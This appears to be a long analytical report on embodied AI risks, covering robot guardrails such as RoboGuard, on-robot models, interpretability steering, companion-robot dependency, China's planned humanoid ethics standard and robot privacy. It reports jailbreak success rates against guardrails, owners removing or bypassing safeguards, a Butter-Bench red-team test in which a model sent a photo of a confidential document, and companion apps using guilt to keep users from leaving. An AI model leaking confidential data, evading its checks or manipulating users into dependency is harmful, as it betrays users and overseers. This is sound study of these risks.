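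In the care home, only the decision gate could help, since moving a walking frame breaks no physical limit. Even both gates together can miss an earlier mistake. *Hearing It Right, Doing It Safely*, a paper about a voice-controlled exoskeleton arm, notes that such guardrails act on the language model's output. If the robot misheard the user, a safe but unwanted plan could pass every check.

Two checks are worth much less if they make the same mistakes. Suppose a robot's model produces 1,000 dangerous plans, the first check misses 5 percent of them and the second misses 10 percent. If the mistakes are unrelated, about 5 plans get past both checks. If the second check misses 80 percent of the plans that the first one missed, 40 get past. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

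Kim and colleagues therefore want the guardrail to share no parameters or training objectives with the model it monitors, and to share as little training data as possible. They acknowledge that this is hard when the guardrail is itself a large model, because models from different companies often learn from overlapping data. They call for ways to measure how correlated two models' failures are.

RoboGuard doesn't meet this standard. In the experiments, GPT-4o both planned the robot's actions and interpreted the safety rules. Using the same model for both matters more for misalignment than for misuse. A gap in GPT-4o's understanding or values would probably affect both copies, but the copy interpreting the rules never receives the user's instructions.

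Adding checks also creates problems. If both gates apply their strictest standard, the robot may freeze, as in the example of the hot pan, so the gates have to coordinate. A large model may also take too long to judge a plan, and the action gate could then make the robot more cautious while it waits. These ideas are sensible, but Kim and colleagues present them in a position paper without measurements, so nobody yet knows how much a full set of layers would add to something like RoboGuard.

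### When the model runs on the robot

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can refuse requests, look for suspicious patterns, close accounts and fix a weakness for everyone at once. When the model runs on the robot, a determined owner can try out instructions for weeks without anyone noticing, decline an update that would fix a weakness, or retrain the model.

The RoboGuard results give a rough idea of how much inside knowledge helps an attacker. The success rate rose from 2.5 to 5.2 percent when attackers could see the guardrail's internal state as well as its inputs and outputs. Those attackers still had to fool the guardrail, but someone who controls the robot's computer might be able to delete the guardrail altogether.

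An action gate that nobody can bypass probably needs hardware support. The manufacturer could make the robot's computer run only software that carries its digital signature, or put the gate on a separate chip that owners can't reprogram. Such locks can also stop owners from repairing their robots and researchers from examining them.

Protecting the manufacturer's own model may not be enough either. Goemans and colleagues note that safeguards are harder to maintain on open-weight models, which anyone can download and change. They add that a smaller model can sometimes match a larger one by doing more computation per answer. If an open-weight model could run the same robot nearly as well, a malicious owner wouldn't need to defeat the original model's safeguards. To prevent this, the robot would have to reject any controller it didn't recognise.

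Another option is to run the checks that need the most understanding on a server and keep the fast physical limits on the robot. RoboGuard's experiments relied on GPT-4o, which runs on OpenAI's servers. The manufacturer then has to decide what the robot may do when the connection drops. The robot could fall back on a short list of simple tasks, but it can't just stop when it is halfway through helping someone out of a chair.

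### Testing whether a chatbot's discretion carries over

PAISI's example of Claude photographing confidential material comes from *Butter-Bench*, by Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025). They used language models to steer a small wheeled robot around an office, mainly to test whether it could deliver butter. The best model completed 40 percent of the tasks, while people who steered the robot remotely averaged 95 percent.

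The researchers also ran an informal security test. They made the model believe that its battery was low and its charger was broken, then offered to fix the charger in return for confidential information. A laptop at an empty desk showed the information, a document clearly marked confidential about staff the company was letting go.

In the published exchanges, a user asked the robot to go to a colleague's desk and describe what it saw. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a photograph that included a laptop. GPT-5 mentioned that the laptop was open but declined, for security reasons, to read or share the text on it. When the user said he would come and close the laptop, GPT-5 told him exactly where it was.

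PAISI compares this with Claude's refusal to reveal a user's secrets in text. It infers that Claude's guardrails are shallow and can fail in an unfamiliar context.

The experiment doesn't establish this. Claude described the screen as showing "what looks like an email inbox", and Sharrock and colleagues suggest that it may not have understood that the document was confidential. They attribute the difference between the two models to how well each interprets images. They report no text-only version of the test, so the comparison with chat is PAISI's own. The published exchanges are also single examples, with no count of how often each model behaved this way. The threat of a dead battery could also have affected the answers.

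A better experiment would separate these explanations. Researchers could give Claude the same picture and request in a chat window and on the robot, many times each and without the battery threat, then repeat both tests after telling it in words that the document is confidential. If the warning made Claude refuse in both settings, poor vision would be the likely cause. If Claude refused in the chat window but complied on the robot even after the warning, PAISI's explanation would look right.

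GPT-5's answers count slightly against PAISI's view, since at least some of the model's restraint carried over to the robot. Both models are now more than a year old, so the result is mainly a reason to test each new model in the body it will control. Either explanation calls for more engineering, but a guardrail wouldn't necessarily have prevented the leak. RoboGuard's privacy rule could have protected the document only if the robot's map had recorded that something confidential was on the screen.

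### Robot constitutions

A robot constitution is a written set of principles that developers can include in the model's instructions for every task. They can also use it to train the model to criticise and revise its own answers against those principles, or give it to a separate checker, as RoboGuard does. Written principles are an attractive way to address misalignment because people can read and debate them, which they can't do directly with the goals encoded in a model's parameters.

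An experiment with RoboGuard measures how much the wording of the rules achieves alone. Ravichandran and colleagues kept the same three rules but stopped the second model from reasoning step by step before applying them. In the office building, the attack success rate rose from 4.3 to 12.8 percent, and to 25.7 percent when they also made the model's answers more random. Without the reasoning, the model overlooked some requirements and got others wrong.

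How well a constitution works therefore depends on the model that interprets it, which is a problem for robots that run small models on board. Consistent with this, *CAPSafe* found that abstract guidelines helped only proprietary models in household tasks.

The robot also has to recognise that a rule applies. A rule about hot objects near children does nothing until the robot has identified the pan as hot and the person nearby as a child, perhaps in poor light. Broad rules also leave gaps. The care-home robot does not obviously break any of RoboGuard's three rules when it moves a walking frame. A specific rule against moving mobility aids would stop it, but someone would have to anticipate that behaviour to write the rule.

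### Reading and steering the model from the inside

Instead of checking what a model proposes, researchers can look at how it arrives there. Each layer of its network produces a long list of activations, *h*. Researchers look for a direction *v* in these numbers that corresponds to an idea, such as moving fast. They can then read how strongly the idea is present by calculating *v · h*, or steer the model by adding more of it:

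$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where *α* sets the strength of the change, and a negative value suppresses the idea.

PAISI's founders presented the first study of this kind on VLAs at a robotics conference in 2025. They found directions linked to ideas such as speed in two openly available models. By changing these directions while the models ran, they altered how the robot moved, in simulation and on a physical arm, without retraining. According to PAISI, the model uses these ideas to reason about behaviour as well as to interpret the instruction. How the ideas combine with the vocabulary for movement is still poorly understood.

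PAISI also cites two 2026 studies that found interpretable, controllable features in VLAs. One used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity down into many simpler features. Because these results come from several groups, the first result is less likely to have been a fluke.

For misalignment, the hope is to detect a harmful goal before the robot acts on it. Published results are still far from that. Speed is a simple concept with a visible effect, but a developer worried about the care-home robot would need to find a goal like "keep this resident in her chair", which the network may not represent in any single direction. The robot might only have learned that moving the frame tends to go with a reward.

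Someone who can steer a robot to be gentler can also steer it to be rougher. Steering requires access to the model's internal activity, which a manufacturer normally won't have if it rents a closed model from another company. A malicious owner will have that access if an open model runs on the robot.

### The same act with a different purpose

Guardrails, constitutions and steering all assume that a sufficiently perceptive system could tell a harmful act from an acceptable one. Chest compressions challenge this assumption, because breaking a rib while giving them may be good care or a crime. The difference depends on intent, consent and what would have happened without the compressions.

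Suppose two situations produce the same sensor readings *s*, but an action is right in one and wrong in the other. Any safeguard that depends only on *s* must either allow the action in both or block it in both, so it will be wrong in one of them. Better cameras don't help if the readings are still identical.

Context usually seems to distinguish helpful actions from harmful ones, which makes the problem much smaller. A man who needs resuscitation is lying still and not breathing, and someone nearby has probably called an ambulance. A robot that noticed these things could distinguish most emergencies from most assaults. But context helps less when the difference depends mainly on someone's intentions. GPT-5's answer about the laptop was helpful if the user meant to close it and harmful if he meant to read it.

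A second reply is that the robot could receive information about purpose and authorisation through a separate channel. A hospital could let only qualified staff order certain procedures, and the robot would verify their identity as a computer system verifies a login. If someone lied about their purpose, the robot would at least have a record of who gave the order, which would make it easier to hold that person responsible.

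Like a robot, a nurse can't see people's intentions, and the law usually judges her by what she could reasonably have believed. Requiring a robot to be right every time would hold it to a higher standard. The comparison is limited, though, because a nurse who thinks a relative is behaving oddly can ask a colleague, and she can lose her licence. A thousand robots with the same model could also all be deceived by the same lie.

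Finally, manufacturers could build robots that refuse the whole class of action. A household robot that never presses hard on anyone's chest can't assault someone that way, but it also can't perform CPR on someone who may die without it. Refusal is a reasonable default for actions that are rarely necessary, as long as nobody assumes that doing nothing is always safe.

The objection weakens the case for engineering most when the owner is malicious. Keeping out an intruder doesn't require knowing his intentions, because he has no authority to give orders. A misaligned robot raises a different problem, since it might do something nobody nearby wants, and asking them could reveal that.

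### Security duties for connected robots

The law on protecting embodied AI from intruders is more developed than the law on misuse by its owners. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of connected products to protect them against unauthorised access and to fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period, which normally lasts at least five years. The main duties apply from December 11, 2027. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product. Cars and medical devices have their own rules.

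From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation requires a machine's control system, where the risks call for it, to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to create a hazardous situation. A UK law on network-connected consumer products already bans easily guessed default passwords and makes manufacturers state how long they will provide security updates.

These duties do well on the tests for policy. They fall on the manufacturer, which can comply with them, and an inspector can check whether a robot accepts commands without verifying the sender. They are also technically feasible, because authentication and signed updates are established methods.

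The EU's Cyber Resilience Act and machinery rule both mainly treat the attacker as an outsider. The Cyber Resilience Act counts a vulnerability as actively exploited when someone has used it without the permission of the system's owner. Its early-warning duty would therefore probably not apply when owners bypass the guardrails on their own robots, even if thousands did so. The machinery rule refers to third parties, which also fits an intruder better than the robot's buyer. Legislators could close this gap by requiring manufacturers to report widespread bypassing of safeguards, whoever does it.

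### Reports and responsibility

Accident reports need more detail when the cause may be a harmful goal. A report that a resident fell because she couldn't reach her walking frame would look like an ordinary accident, even if a harmful goal had caused it. To tell the difference, an investigator would need to know which version of the model was running, who had given it instructions, what plan it produced and whether a guardrail was activated. The AI Act will require reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems, but only once its postponed duties apply.

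The reports also need to reach the company that trained the model. Goemans and colleagues warn that if one or a few models become dominant, a subtle flaw in them can turn up everywhere. Two manufacturers might each dismiss a handful of strange incidents, while the model's provider could notice that they share a cause.

Barez asks who is to blame when a robot injures someone: the user who gave the command, the company that built the robot or the one that trained the model. He notes that existing product liability and consumer protection laws are untested in this situation. Goemans and colleagues also think that several actors in the supply chain will need to coordinate to manage the risks of a model in a physical body. The table shows one way to divide the work, based on what each party can do.

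| Party | Against misuse | Against misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Train the model to refuse harmful tasks and warn robot makers about known weaknesses | Test for unwanted goals and withdraw faulty versions |
| Robot maker | Verify who sends commands and keep the guardrails separate from the model | Test the finished robot and record its plans |
| Operator, such as a care home | Control who may give the robot instructions | Set sensible targets and look for odd patterns, such as walking frames that keep moving |

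An operator can contribute to misalignment without changing the model. The care home would have done so if it had asked for fewer falls and never measured whether residents could still get around. If the manufacturer bore all the liability, the home would have little reason to choose a better target.

Barez proposes making safety independent of the model, with zones around people that a robot's arms can't enter and a physical emergency brake. Both would limit the damage from any harmful goal, whatever its source. But neither would have given the resident her walking frame back. A robot that helps people stand also has to enter the zone, and a humanoid that loses power may fall on someone.

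### How the tests sort the three cases

Some of the tests give different answers for an intruder, a malicious owner and a misaligned model.

| Test | Intruder | Malicious owner | Misaligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a technical measure act on most of the cause? | Largely, through authentication and updates | Partly, when the harm is recognisable | Not yet |
| Can people agree on whether it worked? | Yes | Mostly, except where purpose decides | Only for harm that testers know to look for |
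| Is there an established method? | Yes, from computer security | Early guardrails | Early results from interpretability |
| Does it survive opposition? | Usually, if the owner cooperates | Poorly, if it is software on the robot | Nobody involved need oppose it |
| Can an outsider check compliance? | Yes | Sometimes, from records | Only the testing process, not the result |

Of the three risks, intrusion is the best suited to an engineering solution, and policy can make the known methods compulsory. Misuse by a malicious owner needs both engineering and policy. Guardrails can stop many recognisable harms, but a skilled enough owner can remove software guardrails, and some orders are wrong only because of the owner's reason for giving them. Criminal law and liability have to deal with the harms that guardrails don't stop.

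PAISI is right to place misalignment among the technical risks, in that a law can't give a robot better goals. But "especially amenable" is optimistic if it means that good methods are close. Alt and colleagues rightly say that physical AI will need a new generation of alignment techniques, interpretability tools and evaluations. For now, policy can require testing, records and a way to withdraw a faulty model, and limit where robots work unsupervised.

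Several of the technical problems remain unsolved. Engineers have no tested guardrail against harmful goals in models that produce movements without stating a plan. They also have no standard way to measure whether a guardrail misses the same problems as the model it monitors. Interpretability researchers have not yet shown that they can find a robot's goal, rather than just its speed. The hardest harmful goal to test for may be one that shows up only over months, through actions that each look harmless. For example, a ten-minute benchmark would mark the task as a success if the care-home robot tidied away a walking frame.

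## Emotional attachment and dependency

Published classifications differ more openly on emotional dependency than on any other risk on PAISI's list. PAISI places it among the five risks that seem especially suited to technical solutions. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how robots fail and how attackers exploit them, puts "unhealthy dependencies" under policy, next to economic inequality. Perlo and colleagues class unhealthy relationships with robots as a social risk that seriously lacks governance.

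None of them argues for the placement at length. Ma and colleagues mention regulations on AI dependency that emphasise human oversight, but don't explain how oversight would stop an owner from growing too attached. PAISI argues that a body makes attachment easier and more appealing to more people. That is a reason to worry about the risk, but it doesn't show that engineers can reduce it.

Part of the dispute comes from the word "dependency", which can mean more than emotional dependence. Ma and colleagues also discuss people who lose skills because they have relied on a machine for too long. They treat this as a problem for designers to address with clearer interfaces, user studies and education, but leave emotional dependence to policymakers.

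### What the terms mean and how researchers measure them

Attachment is an emotional bond with a particular robot, strong enough that losing the robot would hurt. Reliance means using the robot for something the person needs, such as getting out of bed or having someone to talk to. Dependency here means that the person struggles to do without the robot and that the relationship is damaging other parts of their life, such as friendships or sleep. These can occur separately. For example, a man may rely on a robot to lift him every morning and feel nothing for it, while a child may love a robot dog and still go out to play with friends.

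Reliance is the easiest to measure, because software can record hours of use and researchers can test what people can still do without the system. Researchers measure attachment with interviews and questionnaires, or by taking the robot away and observing how people react. Dependency questionnaires cover experiences such as distress when the system is unavailable and failed attempts to cut down.

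Hours of use are a poor substitute for the other two measures, because a robot that helps a disabled woman all day would log the same hours as one that had replaced everyone else in her life.

### A four-week trial of chatbots

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers came from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

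Researchers assigned each participant to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. This made nine groups of about 109 people. The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

- Voice users at first seemed less lonely and less dependent than text users, but this advantage shrank among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice.
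- People who discussed personal topics became slightly lonelier than those with a free choice of topic, but tended to be less dependent.
- Among heavy users, non-personal topics went with greater dependence.
- In every group, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable.

The last result is the most likely to alarm people and also the weakest. Fang and colleagues assigned the voice and the topic, but participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one is better or worse than not using one.

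The results on voice and topic are more useful for judging engineering responses. Neither a flatter voice nor steering the conversation away from personal matters reliably protected heavy users, though a designer trying to discourage dependency might well start with these changes.

### What a body adds

In *The benefit of being physically present*, Jamy Li (2015) reviewed 33 experiments that compared robots with characters on a screen. People found a robot more persuasive and viewed it more positively when it was in the room with them. They responded in much the same way to a robot shown on a screen and a virtual character. Physical presence therefore seems to matter more than having a robot's shape.

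A robot's effect on its user can last for weeks. In *Robots at home*, Kidd and Breazeal (2008) gave each of 45 people who wanted to lose weight either a robot coach, a computer program or a paper log. Those with the robot kept recording their meals and exercise for nearly twice as long as the others, and formed a closer relationship with it. This helps someone on a diet, but a companion robot could use the same attachment to keep its owner talking.

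Logan and colleagues (2019) compared a robot bear, an animated version of it on a tablet and an ordinary plush bear in a study of 54 hospitalised children aged three to ten. Children with the robot were more joyful and agreeable during the sessions than those in the other two groups.

All these studies suggest that robots produce stronger responses than screens, but persuasion, liking and good moods are not dependency. The chatbot trial can't show how robots affect dependency, because it didn't test touch or a companion that follows someone from room to room without waiting for them to open an app. It also lasted only four weeks, while a family might own a robot for years. People can also rely on a robot physically as well as emotionally, so a woman who wants to spend less time with hers may still need it to help her to the bathroom.

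A robot might also leave someone with more human company by walking with them to a lunch club, whereas a chatbot can only recommend that they go.

### Companion robots in care homes

In the most informative trial of a companion robot for older people, Moyle and colleagues (2017) studied 415 residents with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. The robot was PARO, a furry seal that moves and makes sounds when someone strokes it. Some homes gave residents PARO for 15 minutes three times a week for ten weeks. Others gave them the same seal with its robotic functions disabled, and a third group continued usual care.

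Video recordings showed that residents with the working robot talked more and looked at it more than those with the disabled seal. Compared with usual care, the robot also increased pleasure and reduced agitation, but a standard questionnaire found no difference in agitation between the groups. Engagement was the robot's only clear advantage over the disabled seal, so much of the benefit may have come from having something soft to hold.

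In a smaller trial with 40 residents of a New Zealand retirement home, loneliness fell over 12 weeks among those who spent time with PARO, relative to a control group (Robinson et al., 2013).

An outright ban on emotional companionship would take these modest but real benefits away from people who often have few alternatives. But neither trial measured dependency, and the researchers limited residents' time with the seal. Someone who lives with a robot has no such limit unless a designer or caregiver sets one.

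### Three safeguards and the evidence for them

Manufacturers can leave out features that encourage intimacy. The founder of HokMind, a Chinese company that builds lifelike humanoids, says it decided against flexible sensors in the robots' skin so that customers wouldn't use the robots for sex, according to 72news.ru's *Китай решил запретить роботам вызывать у людей эмоциональную зависимость* (2026). Manufacturers can also set limits in software, such as having the robot end a conversation when the user says goodbye.

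Some companies' companion apps try to keep users from leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 farewells on popular companion apps. In more than a third of them, the app used tactics such as guilt or a hint that it had something more to tell. In experiments, these tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Removing them would therefore probably reduce use, but the experiments didn't show whether it would reduce dependency.

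Reminding people that the companion is a machine can correct a false belief, and may matter for someone with dementia who thinks a robotic seal is alive. Reminders seem less promising for people who already know. Kahn and colleagues (2012) had 90 children and teenagers play with a humanoid robot called Robovie for 15 minutes, until an experimenter put it in a closet over its objections. Although they could all see that it was a robot, most still said that it had feelings and could be a friend.

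No trial appears to have tested an off switch for a robot's emotional modes in a home. The closest comparison is a study of PARO, a robotic seal, with its functions disabled. Residents engaged with it less than with the working version but didn't do clearly worse in other ways, which is mildly reassuring about the side effects of switching emotional features off. But the researchers made that choice for the residents, whereas a dependent owner may never use the switch. A family member could use it instead, which raises the question of who should have that power.

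### Who decides, and who profits

Force limits are easy to judge because people agree that a broken wrist is bad. They don't agree in the same way about whether attachment is bad. Suppose a widower of 84 talks to his robot for three hours every evening and says these are the best hours of his day. His daughter thinks the robot has replaced her phone calls, and his doctor notices that he is sleeping better. A questionnaire could measure how attached he is, but we couldn't use it to decide which of them is right.

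A definition of dependency that requires damage to something else in his life helps, because he and his daughter can at least check whether he still sees his friends. It doesn't settle the question if his friends have died, because the robot may not have displaced anyone. In that case he needs human company, which engineers can't supply.

Makers are best placed to limit attachment, but they often have a reason to encourage it. The Chinese carmaker Chery announced a toddler-sized humanoid called MoBo in November 2026 and claimed that it would end loneliness among older people, according to Antena 3's *China le interzice cetățenilor să se îndrăgostească de roboții umanoizi* (2026). Demand for AI companions may be large. 24 Канал's *Китай хоче оснастити роботів-компаньйонів кнопкою вимкнення емоцій* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 98 percent of respondents were willing to try one, though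 the technology company Tencent, which published the survey, has an interest in that answer. A study reported in March 2026 found that almost half of young people had turned to virtual companions when lonely.

An illustrative calculation shows how far liability would have to reach to change a company's mind. Suppose a companion robot costs $30 a month to subscribe to, and a healthier design leads the average owner to cancel six months earlier. The maker loses $180 per owner. If the design prevents one case of serious dependency for every 50 owners, the maker would have to expect to pay more than

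$$\frac{\$180}{0.02} = \$9{,}000$$

for each case before the healthier design was worth adopting. Few owners are likely to recover that much. They would have to prove that they were dependent, that the robot caused it and that the harm was worth the money. Many wouldn't want to sue at all, because they like the robot.

On these two tests, Ma and colleagues' placement looks better than PAISI's. Engineers can build the safeguards cheaply, but they can't decide how much attachment is too much, and their employer may not want them to succeed. PAISI's placement is more persuasive for features that manipulate users, since a designer can remove those without deciding what a healthy relationship with a robot is.

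### China's proposed ethics standard

China has gone further than most countries in trying to write such limits for robots. On December 2, 2026, its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) published a plan for a mandatory national standard, "Humanoid robots: ethical design requirements". *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, describes the planned contents.

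The standard would set five requirements for makers on relations between people and robots. The table also lists how an inspector might check each one, but these checks are inferences and not part of the plan.

| Planned requirement | How an inspector could check it |
|---|---|
| The robot keeps telling users that it is a robot while it is switched on | Switch it on and watch |
| One touch turns off the emotional mode | Press the control, then see whether the behaviour changes |
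| The user actively confirms intimate physical contact beforehand | Test it, once somebody has defined "intimate" |
| The robot limits excessive emotional companionship | Needs a threshold for "excessive" |
| The robot doesn't induce users to become emotionally dependent | Needs conversation records and the goals used in training |

The first two are easy to check but seem the least likely to prevent dependency. The last two address the problem more directly, but nobody has published a way to measure compliance. The rule on intimate contact would also need care, because a robot that washes an elderly patient touches her intimately every day, and she may be unable to give confirmation.

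Beyond attachment, the planned standard would cover algorithms, social fairness and the tracing of responsibility, and set out separate duties for those who develop, make, operate, regulate and recycle robots. Each robot would carry a unique identifier that nobody can alter. To protect privacy, the standard would require informed consent, automatic protection in private settings, encryption of biometric data, deletion within set time limits and irreversible erasure when a robot is scrapped.

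MIIT's reasons are that humanoids are moving quickly into family companionship, elder care and childcare, and that the industry has no common binding rules. The ministry says distorted emotional bonds with robots threaten people's dignity and physical and mental well-being. According to TRT Haber's *Çin, insanların robotlara aşık olmasını önlemek için yeni kurallar hazırladı*, it also wants companionship and safety functions to stay available without payment barriers, especially for older people. That would help with a problem the other requirements miss, which is that a company has a strong hold over a lonely customer if it can charge them to keep a companion talking.

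The plan has not yet reached the stage of draft rules, though some news reports describe it that way. From December 3 to 9, the ministry asked for comments on whether to develop the standard and eight others, on subjects such as electrical and mechanical safety. ABC Color's *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026) reports that drafting is due to take 18 months, so the standard is unlikely to be ready before mid-2028. By then Chinese factories will have built about 150,000 more humanoids if output stays at its 2026 level of about 100,000 a year. The public plan doesn't specify whether those robots would get the off switch in an update.

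The manufacturers UBTech, Unitree and AgiBot will help draft the standard, along with public bodies and universities. The manufacturers know what is feasible, but they also have a reason to prefer inexpensive requirements, such as a reminder and a button, over a strict definition of excessive companionship. UBTech's lifelike humanoid can display more than 20 emotional states, according to TRT Haber.

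Two days before MIIT's announcement, China's science ministry released guidelines for robot research and development that deal more directly with the maker's incentive. Developers must not set longer use or stronger attachment as optimisation goals, as Global Times' *China issues ethical guidelines for intelligent robot R&D to promote responsible innovation* reports. For robots meant for long-term companionship, they should assess how hard leaving would be for users and give them a way to end the relationship. They should also do special risk assessments for robots aimed at children, older people and people with disabilities.

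A ban on optimising for attachment is a good rule in principle because it targets a cause the developer controls, but it would be fairly easy to evade. A company that trained its robot to maximise subscription renewals could produce much the same behaviour without mentioning attachment. An inspector would have to examine both the stated training goal and what the robot does to keep its customers.

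### Laws on AI companions

China already has binding rules for software companions. In December 2025 its internet regulator published a draft for services that imitate human personality and engage users emotionally. The draft would have required providers to assess users' emotional state and level of dependence and intervene where necessary, according to CNews' *Китай выпустил проект правил взаимодействия с антропоморфным ИИ* (2025).

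China's final rules took effect in July 2026. Adevărul's *China pune frână iubirii dintre oameni și roboți* reports that they forbid providers from offering minors virtual partners or relatives, and from using emotional manipulation to create dependence or undermine users' real relationships. Providers must also remind users that they are dealing with an AI system. TRT Haber adds that children under 14 need a parent's consent to use the services. Hindustan Times' *China proposes rules to prevent people from getting emotionally attached* describes a ban on all companion services for minors, but the narrower ban on virtual partners and relatives seems more likely, since a consent rule for under-14s would have little purpose if all companion services were banned for minors.

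A humanoid that holds conversations through one of these services may well fall under the July rules. But the rules weren't written for embodied AI, and they barely address physical behavior such as hugging an owner or following a child around the house.

American laws on companion chatbots might similarly apply to robots. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts simple voice-controlled speakers that don't do this, which suggests that the law would cover a companion robot. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise, and must remind users they know are minors at least every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. Since November 2025, New York has required companion services to disclose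 that they aren't human at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours.

Both laws rely heavily on reminding users that they are talking to an AI, which seems to be the safeguard least suited to people who already know that. The right to sue under California's law may matter more, but only for violations that a user can prove.

European law is less specific. Perlo and colleagues note that the AI Act prohibits some manipulative techniques. They suggest that its protection of fundamental rights could extend to unhealthy attachments if legislators specified how. They also point to voluntary IEEE standards on how robots affect human well-being.

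### When the maker withdraws the robot

Moxie was a small $799 robot with an animated face, made for children of about five to ten. It talked with them about their feelings and was meant to help them practise social skills. In December 2024 its American maker, Embodied, told owners it was closing because an investor had pulled out of a funding round. Moxie needed the company's cloud servers to hold a conversation, so it would stop working when they shut down. Embodied gave parents a letter to help them explain this to their children, and some parents posted videos of children in tears.

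Moxie could cause this distress without being faulty, manipulative or even especially habit-forming. A reminder that it was a machine wouldn't have prevented the distress, nor would an off switch, since the children were upset that someone else had turned the robot off. A child with a healthy attachment could be just as sad as a dependent one.

Running the model on the robot would have helped. Former Embodied engineers did something close to this by releasing OpenMoxie, software that lets owners run a replacement server at home. But it came only after the announcement, it needs a parent with some technical skill, and it existed only through the goodwill of people who were losing their jobs. A restored robot that didn't remember the child might also be only a partial comfort.

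A right to sue would do little for these families, because a company that has run out of money can't pay them. The company's duty to them has to apply before the first sale. A law could require makers of companion robots to deposit their server software with a third party and set aside enough money to keep the service running for, say, a year after they close. Families would then have time to prepare a child or move to a replacement server. This requirement would raise the price of the robots and might keep some small companies out of the market, and it wouldn't help if a motor failed and nobody made the part any more.

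## Privacy and the data robots collect

Moxie needed its maker's servers to hold a conversation, so it had to send what children said outside the home. Many household robots send data out in a similar way. PAISI, which places privacy among the risks best suited to engineering, describes the danger as leaks of sensitive information or inappropriate access to it. That is largely a security problem. Perlo and colleagues describe a wider danger that includes using recordings to train future models without the informed consent of the people in them. This use involves no security breach, and the robot is working as its maker intended.

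Security engineering can reduce unauthorised access, which both owners and makers want to prevent. When the maker has authorised the collection, the question is what the law should permit. A single recording can raise both problems at different points, so it helps to follow it from capture to deletion.

Suppose a woman asks her household robot to fetch her glasses from the bedside table. Its camera also records her sister, who is staying for the weekend, and a packet of antidepressants on the table.

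### Capture

If a robot's camera never takes a readable picture, no later step can expose one. In *Designing Privacy-Preserving Visual Perception for Robot Navigation Based on User Privacy Preferences*, Huang, Pan and colleagues (2026) asked 62 people what they would accept from a robot's camera. About two-thirds wouldn't let a robot clearly scan everything in their private spaces. Most preferred a camera that records at low resolution over software that degrades a sharp picture afterwards.

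In a second survey, 149 people looked at pictures that a real robot had taken as it approached things like a passport, a face and a private chat. They chose the resolution at which each picture no longer seemed to contain private information. The most common choice was 32 by 32 pixels for pictures taken from more than 3 metres away, but most people wanted 16 by 16 or 8 by 8 for those taken within half a metre. Huang and colleagues therefore propose a camera that lowers its resolution as the robot gets closer, with settings the user can change.

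A robot often needs the most detail at close range. It might cross a bedroom with a 16-by-16-pixel image, but it would struggle to tell glasses from sunglasses. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that low resolution can harm navigation. Their surveys measured preferences rather than how well the robot worked. Respondents were about 27 on average and judged pictures online, so an 80-year-old who lives with a robot might choose differently.

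### Blurring on the robot

If the camera has to be sharp, software can hide private objects before anything else uses the video. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Privacy Preservation for Robot Visual Perception*, built a system in which the user writes a rule, such as never showing laptops, medication or people. A detection model looks for these objects in each frame. The software then blurs them until the estimated chance that the whole video obeys the rule is above a threshold the user has set. Slightly simplified, the estimate after frame *k* is

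$$G_k = G_{k-1} \times p_k$$

where *p_k* is a lower bound on the chance that frame *k* obeys the rule.

The system hid an average of 97 percent of private objects in one set of test videos and 94 percent in another. A wheeled robot performed its driving tasks identically with and without the blurring, and still stopped for pedestrians whose faces the system had hidden.

Once a rule called for hiding five or more kinds of object, the software recognised fewer of the objects meant to stay visible, because the blurs covered some of them too. Checking a frame for one kind of object took 159 milliseconds without a graphics card, and the time grew in proportion to the number of kinds. Five kinds would therefore take about 0.8 seconds a frame, which is slow for a robot moving around people.

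The guarantee also weakens as the video gets longer, because the formula multiplies the *p_k* values of all the frames. A household robot may run all day, but if *p_k* were 99.9 percent for every frame, the guarantee would fall below one half in about two minutes at six frames a second.

### What a map gives away

A maker could keep every image on the robot and send out only what another program needs, such as a map for planning routes. In *Seeing Less Is Not Seeing Safely*, Xu and Ayday (2026) tested how much this exported data reveals. They trained attack software on 80 simulated household scenes, chose the best attacks using 20 more, and tested those on another 20.

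Xu and Ayday compared three kinds of map of the free floor space, none of which named any objects. The metric map kept true positions and distances. The normalised map kept the shape of the space but removed its real size and location. The topological map kept only which points connect to which. In one attack, the software received a slightly altered copy of a map and had to identify which of 20 scenes it came from. They repeated this test with a separate set of simulated houses.

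| Map | Trips completed | Correct matches, original scenes | Correct matches, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric | 100% | 97.0% | 100% |
| Normalised | 100% | 53.2% | 57.3% |
| Topological | 100% | 78.2% | 49.7% |
| Random guess | not applicable | 5.0% | 5.0% |

Removing the true distances improved privacy considerably, and there was no measured difference in how well the robot could navigate with each map. But removing more information didn't always help. In the original scenes, the topological map was easier to match than the normalised one, even though it contains the least geometry.

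Other tasks involved a trade-off between privacy and accuracy. To check for collisions, a program needs the size and position of each obstacle. When Xu and Ayday rounded these to the nearest 10 centimetres, the attackers' score for identifying objects from their shapes fell from 0.704 to 0.556, where 1 is perfect. The attackers could still identify the type of room perfectly. The score for detecting collisions also fell, from 1.000 to 0.950. In a real home, the rounding would reduce some of the privacy risk but add a risk of injury.

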